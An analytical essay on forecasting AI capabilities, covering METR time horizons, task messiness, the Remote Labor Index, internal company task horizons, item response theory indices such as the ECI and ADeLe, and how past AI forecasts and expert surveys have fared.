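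An average crash rate barely reflects how cars handle such events. If a situation like this occurs once in a million miles, a fleet would meet it about 270 times in 270 million miles. The fleet could handle it badly every time without changing the injury figures, as long as nobody got hurt. Waymo's record is good evidence that AI can drive safely in a complicated setting on most days, but much weaker evidence about the unusual days that determine where the cars may operate without a driver.

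### Scoring the mess in a task

Few people would try to count the states in office work. METR's messiness factors are a more practical substitute, and several of them correspond to the textbook properties. Kwa and colleagues phrase the 16 factors as yes-or-no questions. For example, an environment counts as changing only if it changes in ways that matter even when the agent does nothing. Another question is whether the effects of the agent's actions are hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. A task gets a messiness point if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.

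Two contractors and a researcher answered the questions for each of the longer tasks, and each task's score was the number of yeses. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate its length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and the messiness scores explained a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. If two tasks take people equally long but one scores four points higher, models would succeed at the messier one about 32 percentage points less often. This is one of the clearest signs that human working time is not a sufficient measure of difficulty.

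Even so, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves.

Forecasters should not extend the 8-point penalty to much messier work. The penalty would lower the success rate by 47 points between the average task and a research paper with a messiness score of 9. If the paper scored 15, the drop would be 96 points, which would put a model that succeeds at 60% of average tasks below zero. The researchers included factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the measured effect is probably too large and may fit much older or newer models badly.

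The study's records of failed attempts help explain why messiness matters. In one task, the agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface and knew that a nearby file explained it. They usually guessed the commands first and read the file only after an error. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved finding a hidden mathematical function when every test of it had a cost. Like poker, these tasks hide information, and the agent has to decide what is worth finding out. All the models often had trouble judging whether their solution was right when the environment gave no feedback.

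METR's tasks also left out much of what makes a workplace complicated. None required a mouse, and none required an agent to cooperate or compete with anyone. Time horizons are much shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight, which suggests that the missing features can greatly affect performance.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. It uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. An agent gets the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was introduced, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

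In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

We can use METR's success curve to compare this rise with the trend in time horizons. If the curve is as steep as in the earlier example (*b* = 0.6), going from 2.5% to 41.3% on the same projects takes 5.5 doublings of the horizon, or one every 2.3 months. With a much steeper curve (*b* = 1), the horizon would double every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's own tasks. The calculation assumes that length and success are related in freelance work as they are in software, which nobody has shown. Still, it gives no sign that progress has been slower on realistic projects than on benchmarks.

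These projects are realistic tasks, but their environment is fairly simple. The brief stays the same, nobody else edits the files, and the agent can throw away a bad draft and start again. Employees rarely work under all three conditions. The index is therefore good evidence that AI can now deliver much of what a freelancer delivers, but weaker evidence of what it can do in jobs where most of the difficulty comes from colleagues and changing plans.

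### Task horizons inside the companies

Some of the best data on such jobs comes from the AI companies. Naam used it to test the benchmark trends. He compared the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length predicted from benchmarks. He made the prediction by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons.

When Naam matched the models on both sides, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best models of 1 September 2026, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

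The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. The table applies METR's curve to them, taking the middle of each range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

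The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes used in Naam's ratio, though estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. The same curve predicts a 25% success rate on an 11.5-hour task, the median length in the Remote Labor Index, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that OpenAI's internal numbers are not unusually low for realistic work.

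Agents can be useful even if their 80% horizon is short. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task and the result takes half an hour to check, giving it the task saves almost an hour on average. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would in theory have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement.

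Naam's essay lists three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert. Nobody measured the 26.7 hours directly, and the figure exceeds the 16 hours above which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. An error of one or two doublings would be unsurprising, but closing the 33-fold gap would take an error of five doublings, and closing the 133-fold gap would take seven, so a conversion error can explain only part of the difference.

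Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain much of the difference between Naam's two sets of ratios. Matching the models cuts the gap to about a quarter, if he used the same internal horizons in both comparisons. But Anthropic's lead cannot explain the 33-fold or 41-fold gap that remains after matching.

Anthropic has not published a comparable horizon, but it does measure how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The increase shows rapid growth in delegation, but the figure can't be converted into a task length. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on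 the model of that name, concludes that AI is automating some parts of research while people remain involved, which is consistent with a short internal horizon.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it sounds, because such tasks lower an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Some of the work that researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone who has only the instructions, perhaps because it needs a password or a manager's decision. METR removes such faults from its tasks where it can. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on possible tasks, with *b* = 0.6, and 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. Its measured 50% horizon falls by a third, to 2.7 hours. Its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 10, because the agent now has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have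 an 80% horizon. Naam's comparison uses the 80% level, so it is very sensitive to flaws in the tasks.

The two sides may also count human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, who may need 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, a task it counts as 12 minutes might count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam's warning would still hold for anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, because the right unit for predicting when AI can do an experienced employee's work is that employee's time.

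He claims that the gap is growing, but how much it grew depends on the success rate. In the table, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while a trend that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold. The gap therefore became about one and a half times as wide. At 80%, where OpenAI's horizon hardly moved, it became about three times as wide. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents during those months. The agents' abilities grew faster than these figures suggest if researchers handed over messier work as the agents improved, and more slowly if researchers got better at choosing suitable tasks.

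## Predicting success from several task features at once

Working time, messiness and ease of checking each partly explain why a task is hard for AI, so it makes sense to use them together. This requires a common scale for models and tasks, and a way to place a new task on it before any model has tried it. Psychologists who study school tests have long built such scales using item response theory.

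### Ability minus difficulty

In item response theory, every person or model has an ability, every question or task has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty))).

Epoch AI's mathematics index uses this formula, with the slope *a* measuring how sharply a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Chess ratings and METR's success curve use versions of it. Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the results.

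Suppose that three models have taken one or both of two tests, and every slope is 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not taken |
| Middle model | 95% | 27% |
| New model | not taken | 73% |

Under the formula, a model that scores 73% on a test has an ability one unit above the test's difficulty. A score of 95% means three units above, and 27% means one unit below. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model has an ability of 1 and the middle model has 3. The hard test must then have a difficulty of 4, and the new model an ability of 5. The old and new models have no test in common, but they can be compared because the middle model took both tests. The formula also predicts the missing scores. The new model should score about 99% on the easy test, and the old model about 5% on the hard test.

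The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which treats each benchmark as a single question and a model's average score as its chance of success. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still separate the models, so the index can run for years.

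The fit determines only relative positions, so someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores mean little by themselves, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a tradeoff of combining so many benchmarks. METR's time horizon uses the same theory but ties ability to human working time, which people understand.

The index and the time horizon agree well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, and it explained 85% of the variation among models kept out of the fit. Individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

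A single index of ability hides differences between models. Claude models did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for using the index to detect a sudden acceleration still reported one 38% of the time on average.

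### Difficulty before the first attempt

The index can place a benchmark only after models have taken it. Even then, Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. A forecaster needs to know the difficulty of a task earlier than that, and can try to predict it from the task's features:

difficulty = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ...

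Each *x* is a feature that people can observe in advance, and each *w* is a weight estimated from tasks that models have already tried. Psychologists call this the linear logistic test model.

In an invented example, difficulty starts at 1 for a clean one-hour task and rises by 0.5 for each doubling of human working time and by 0.3 for each point of messiness. A four-hour task with four points of messiness has a difficulty of 1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2. A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 27% chance of completing it, compared with 55% for an equally long task with no messiness. If the best models gain 1.5 units of ability a year, they will reach a 50% chance on the messy task in eight months.

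The example requires forecasts of both the task's difficulty and the models' future ability. Most research on task features concerns task difficulty.

### Eighteen demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated test questions on 18 scales. The resulting collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

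| Group | What the scales measure |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Searching for details, understanding text, expressing ideas, forming concepts, finding relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logic, quantities, space |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences, and everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is, and how much work it involves |

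The last scale is the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so human working time is one of the 18 features. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for every level. The language model GPT-4o used these to rate all the questions. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of the questions and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

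A model's ability on each of the same scales is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Comparing abilities with demands helps explain results that look contradictory. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand around 4 or even 5 on some scales.

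To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models, which turned a question's 19 numbers into a probability. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher probability than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues report these weighted averages:

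| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to make the same predictions. It did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks, and on unfamiliar benchmarks it fell much further than the ratings' score did. This suggests that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also reliable, with an average error of about four percentage points even on unfamiliar benchmarks.

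Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary on the company's website, says that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate. That figure may come from the study's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If so, it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. Always predicting success would have been right for about 71% of the questions, the share that GPT-4o answered correctly.

The method was weakest at predicting how reasoning models would do on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is where forecasters most need it. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few very hard questions, because the best models still answered many questions at the top level correctly. They also left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and their scales don't yet cover images or robots. So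 the good results apply mainly to short questions with a definite answer, which AI tends to master early.

These tests also used models that had already answered thousands of the questions. They show that someone who knows a model well can predict how it will do on a new question, which is easier than predicting how next year's model will do.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends the approach to agents. It adds task features to item response theory to predict success on programming tasks that no agent has tried. Some features are ratings by a language model, such as how easy the result is to verify or how much specialist knowledge the task needs. Others are embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces from the task's text. Combining the two sometimes worked better than either alone. The method can also make more limited predictions for new agents. *Capabilities Ain't All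 You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything.

### A portfolio of attributes

ADeLe describes the mental demands of a question. For longer work, a proposal from 2026 is to record a portfolio of practical attributes for every task:

- how long a skilled person takes alone, and how long with AI;
- what the person's time costs, and what the person and the AI cost together;
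- what similar work costs in labour outside the test, and how many days or weeks it takes from start to finish;
- what someone would pay for the result;
- how much information a person had to give the AI when they worked together.

The forecaster fits a difficulty formula to these attributes and looks at the prediction errors. Suppose the formula predicts that a model will complete 60 of 100 tasks, including 24 of the 40 that require asking a colleague for missing information. If the model completes only 10 of those 40 but does about as well as predicted on the rest, whether a task requires information from someone else is a good candidate for the next attribute.

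The preferred measure among these attributes is the combined cost of human and AI labour. For example, a job costs $500 if an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs five hours alone, or $140 if the engineer needs one hour and $40 of AI use. Measuring cost lets programmers work as they normally do, which helps because METR has trouble timing people on long tasks and few programmers now want to do days of work without AI. Cost also covers tasks that involve several people, and it gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's. Unlike the price of a freelance job, it doesn't depend on how much the client wants the result.

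The main problem is that AI gets cheaper. If the $40 of AI use falls to $4, the cost of the job drops from $140 to $104, though the job is no easier. People also hand over more of the work as models improve. The suggested remedy is to keep separate sets of tasks, such as one for the second quarter of 2026 and one for early 2027, and price each with the tools of its time. This helps with comparisons, but it doesn't solve the deeper problem that a task's cost is low partly because AI can already do most of it, which makes using cost to predict what AI can do partly circular.

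A portfolio is also harder to understand than working time alone. People have no intuition for a list of eight numbers, so they have more trouble noticing when a sample of tasks is unrepresentative.

Forecasts that use several attributes may also be less robust. In software, long tasks tend to be messy as well, and a formula that fits both attributes may give most of the weight to the wrong one. This error matters only when someone applies the formula to a field where long tasks are clean. Using fewer attributes reduces the risk and may lose little accuracy, since six of ADeLe's features predicted success nearly as well as the full set. A forecaster might start with working time, messiness and ease of checking, and add another attribute only if it improves predictions for tasks outside the original sample.

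### Six routes to a benchmark score

Forecasting when models will succeed at a task requires predicting the ability of future models as well as the task's difficulty. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. Four of the methods first predict a measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. That measure is either the Elo rating or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. PC-1 is therefore similar to the ECI but simpler.

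The researchers sorted their 38 models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second. Then they fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. Only models that were the best available when they came out counted towards the typical errors, given here in percentage points:

| Measure of ability in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
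|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method that performed best predicted PC-1 from release date, then benchmark score from PC-1. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which replaces PC-1 with Elo, because most leading models had an Elo rating but not all had the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. The ranking of methods is tentative because there were few leading models to test on and some test periods lasted only two months.

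The forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 87% for the best agents and 54% for simple ones. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still about the best result in January. The same model scored about 74% with a minimal agent on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The forecast was about 6 points too high for the best agents, which is within the method's usual error, and about 20 points too low for simple ones.

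The two misses probably have different causes. The method assumed that scores on this benchmark could reach 100%, but faulty tasks can make the highest possible score lower. For the simple agents, the researchers extrapolated mostly from models that had not learned to reason at length. Models had apparently acquired much of the skill that programmers used to build into elaborate agents.

The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, is much harder to prove wrong. The best estimate for when agents would match human experts was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

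### Whether the scale has a unit

All these methods measure ability in units that someone has chosen, so equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in capability. This matters most for judging whether progress is accelerating.

The mathematics shows why. Take the formula from item response theory, and replace every ability *C* with *h* = e^*C* and every difficulty *D* with *t* = e^*D*. The chance of success becomes

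*h*^*a* / (*h*^*a* + *t*^*a*),

which is exactly the same number as before. Yet if *C* rises by the same amount every year, *h* grows exponentially. No benchmark score can favour one version over the other, because both predict every score identically.

Real models show the same effect. The table uses abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for four OpenAI models, in the index's original units, and their formula for converting an ability into a time horizon in minutes, e^(3.69*C* − 4.58):

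| Model | Released | Ability | Gain per month | Implied time horizon | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | | 7 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.073 | 46 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.058 | 108 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.035 | 181 minutes | 18 minutes |

The pace of progress across the four models halved when measured on the ability scale but more than tripled when measured in minutes. Someone could therefore use the same models to argue that AI progress was slowing down or that it was speeding up.

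Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Reasoning models do especially well on such tests. Part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 could therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But nobody has a separate measure of impressiveness to check this against.

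Agreement between indices is only slightly better evidence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from other benchmarks, and one of its main estimates changed by only 3% when the ECI replaced that index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, replaced the ECI with another index, and two of its main effects kept the same direction. These results support the order of the models, but they are much weaker evidence about the distances between them, because even a plain ranking, which discards the distances, correlates with the ECI at about 0.97.

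Zhou and colleagues tried to tie the levels of their scales to the share of people who can answer a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. In principle, this makes the levels independent of current models and benchmarks, but they are still rough. For example, the researchers give a puzzle that most five-year-olds can solve as a possible level 4. In the puzzle, a girl named Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that someone has moved it.

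The best reply to the objection is that forecasters can choose a scale by testing how well past trends on it predicted later models, whether or not its unit is natural. METR measured a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2 (early 2019) and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023). A straight line through those two points would have predicted a horizon of about 5.5 minutes for August 2025 if plotted in minutes, and about 55 minutes if plotted on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5 reached 3.6 hours, which is about 40 times the first prediction and four times the second. The logarithmic scale's smaller error is a good reason to prefer it.

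In practice, acceleration then also means that models arrive earlier than the better trend predicted. By that standard, GPT-5 was about 14 months early. A figure in months is easier to interpret than a change in slope, and anyone can check it against the calendar. It still depends on METR's tasks, and a different set could give a different figure.

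## How forecasts made from markers have turned out

People can score a forecast only if they know what the forecaster predicted, by when and with what probability. Few forecasts about AI include all three, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) illustrates how long forecasts can take to resolve. It grades eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, would arrive by 2027. After two years, three predictions were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

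### The canaries of 2020 and 2021

Cremer and Whittlestone gave no dates for their canaries, so their forecasts can be scored only on whether each canary arrives before the milestones that depend on it.

| Milestone | Canary it should follow | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Symbol-like representations | Reached around 2020 by large language models |
| Mathematical reasoning | Symbol-like representations | Reached: olympiad gold in 2025, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
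| Learning how to learn | Flexible memory | Partly reached in 2020, when GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt |
| Coping with late rewards | Flexible memory | Partly reached: agents finish software tasks that take people many hours |
| Continual learning | Flexible memory | Not clearly reached: models still learn mainly in separate training runs |

Neither canary gave a usable warning. Models can now keep notes and search files, which is a kind of flexible memory, but this became common only after GPT-3 could already learn from its prompt. Networks may have formed symbol-like representations before anyone noticed, or may have managed without them. No test for these representations became standard, so nobody could have used them as a warning in either case.

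The canary, or early warning sign, that Cremer and Whittlestone added in 2021 was the ability to use concepts that a scene doesn't show, such as number or intention. Models can now reason in words about what someone intends, but they still miscount mugs in a picture, so whether AI has reached this canary depends on which concept one tests.

The map probably failed because it treated the limitations of deep learning as separate problems, when training on far more text with far more computing power reduced many of them together. The 2021 paper also gave a hypothetical example about voter manipulation, in which progress in sentiment analysis (judging the feelings a text expresses) might warn of more persuasive bots. Chatbots improved at sentiment analysis and persuasion through the same training, so progress in the first gave little advance warning of the second.

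Cremer and Whittlestone took the word "canary" from a 2020 article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full. Etzioni proposed four canaries:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems;
- cars that drive as well as people;
- AI that can do a doctor's whole job;
- a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

AI reached the conversation marker first, with ChatGPT appearing less than three years after Etzioni's forecast. Driverless cars still have trouble with closed freeways. Etzioni expected "ample time" between the collapse of a canary (AI reaching one of his markers) and human-level AI. The response objected that a canary close to human-level AI would leave little time to prepare, and compared waiting for one to funding disease control only after an epidemic has begun. Nobody can check Etzioni's claim until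 human-level AI arrives, but some forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, about five years after ChatGPT.

### Signs of a fast or slow path

Around the start of 2025, a post on LessWrong described a slow and a fast path to AGI and listed signs that would tell them apart. On the fast path, there should be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

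| Sign of the fast path | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving and become superhuman on very hard tests | Yes, most clearly in mathematics |
| Their training methods also work on tasks without clear right answers | Partly: judgement has improved but lags behind |
| People use agents for longer and longer tasks | Yes in software, though agents are reliable only on short tasks |
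| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably by the end of 2025 | Late: OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026 |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Unclear, since nobody has agreed how to count breakthroughs |

Most of the evidence fits the fast scenario, but the slow scenario was partly right. In the slow scenario, AI made its largest gains on self-contained tasks with clear answers, which is roughly what happened. The scenario was wrong in making tasks of more than a few hours especially difficult for AI.

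The slow scenario also had AI speeding up human researchers "by only a factor of two". METR has since estimated that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled. That is a much bigger change than doubling researchers' speed, so it isn't a sign of the slow scenario. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips and experiments, so overall progress speeds up by less than their work does.

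The post is more useful for describing what has happened than for forecasting dates. Few of its signs have thresholds, so two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which path they indicate. Its writer could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028, even on the fast path, and that date is still in the future.

### Milestones in expert surveys

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers several times when AI will be able to do particular things. In its 2016 survey, 352 researchers responded. Some of their median dates were far off:

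| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | About 2022 | Robots could not do this by then |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | About 2050 | The model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |

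The respondents may have judged difficulty by what people find hard. Far more people can learn to fold a shirt than can win the Putnam, but Moravec argued that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts between 2022 and 2024 still expected that AI would need years to write such essays or to beat an expert at answering questions that anyone can easily look up. These errors are harder to excuse, because language models were already close to doing both.

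The surveys' best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as machines outperforming people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Neither date has arrived, but such large revisions suggest that the earlier forecasts rested on little evidence. It is also hard to see why the two events are forecast 69 years apart when they sound so similar, even allowing for the time it takes to put a technology to use.

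### Tournaments and panels

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022, but it scored about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

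| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

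Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such a rule. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule.

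The institute's newer panel follows experts over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The experts were right that such a result was likely, but a 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year, so the timing was a considerable surprise.

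The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

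Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings, or about one every seven months. This matches METR's original trend, so the median expert in effect ignored the recent acceleration. The panel's longer forecast is harder to explain, because the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which is another 1.2 doublings but over at least three years. At one doubling every 3.6 months after May, the 80% horizon would have passed eight hours in October 2026.

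Some of the panel's questions will be harder to score. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticises one that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. If the world in 2030 fits none of the three descriptions, it will be hard to say who was right.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

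Forecasts based on time horizons are among the most precise, but recently most have been too low. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* predicted a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. METR's measurements for 2025 suggested 135 days, but the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by slower growth. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported about 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 4.4-fold at the predicted rate. The forecast period runs until August 2027, so the prediction could still prove correct.

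On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up.

Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and agents had built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

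Nobody can score the original forecast exactly, because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours and the year has a few weeks left. At one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 would grow to about 65 hours by the end of December, and starting from Opus 4.6 would give almost 100. Reaching Cotra's 80th percentile required only one doubling every 4.3 months, so the outcome is probably above it. The miss came from giving too much weight to the long-run trend when there were already signs of a faster one.

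The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by November 2026, but it could still come in 2027. METR's staff were also cautious in an informal poll, giving on average a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, but only a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

Changes to the test make such forecasts harder to score. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published its larger task set, in which it had also revised 53 of the old tasks. This raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only about 10%, but raised GPT-5's by 55%. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error in the human working times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If METR corrected an error of that size, a result of 24 hours could become about 10 to 55 hours, a wider range than Cotra's.

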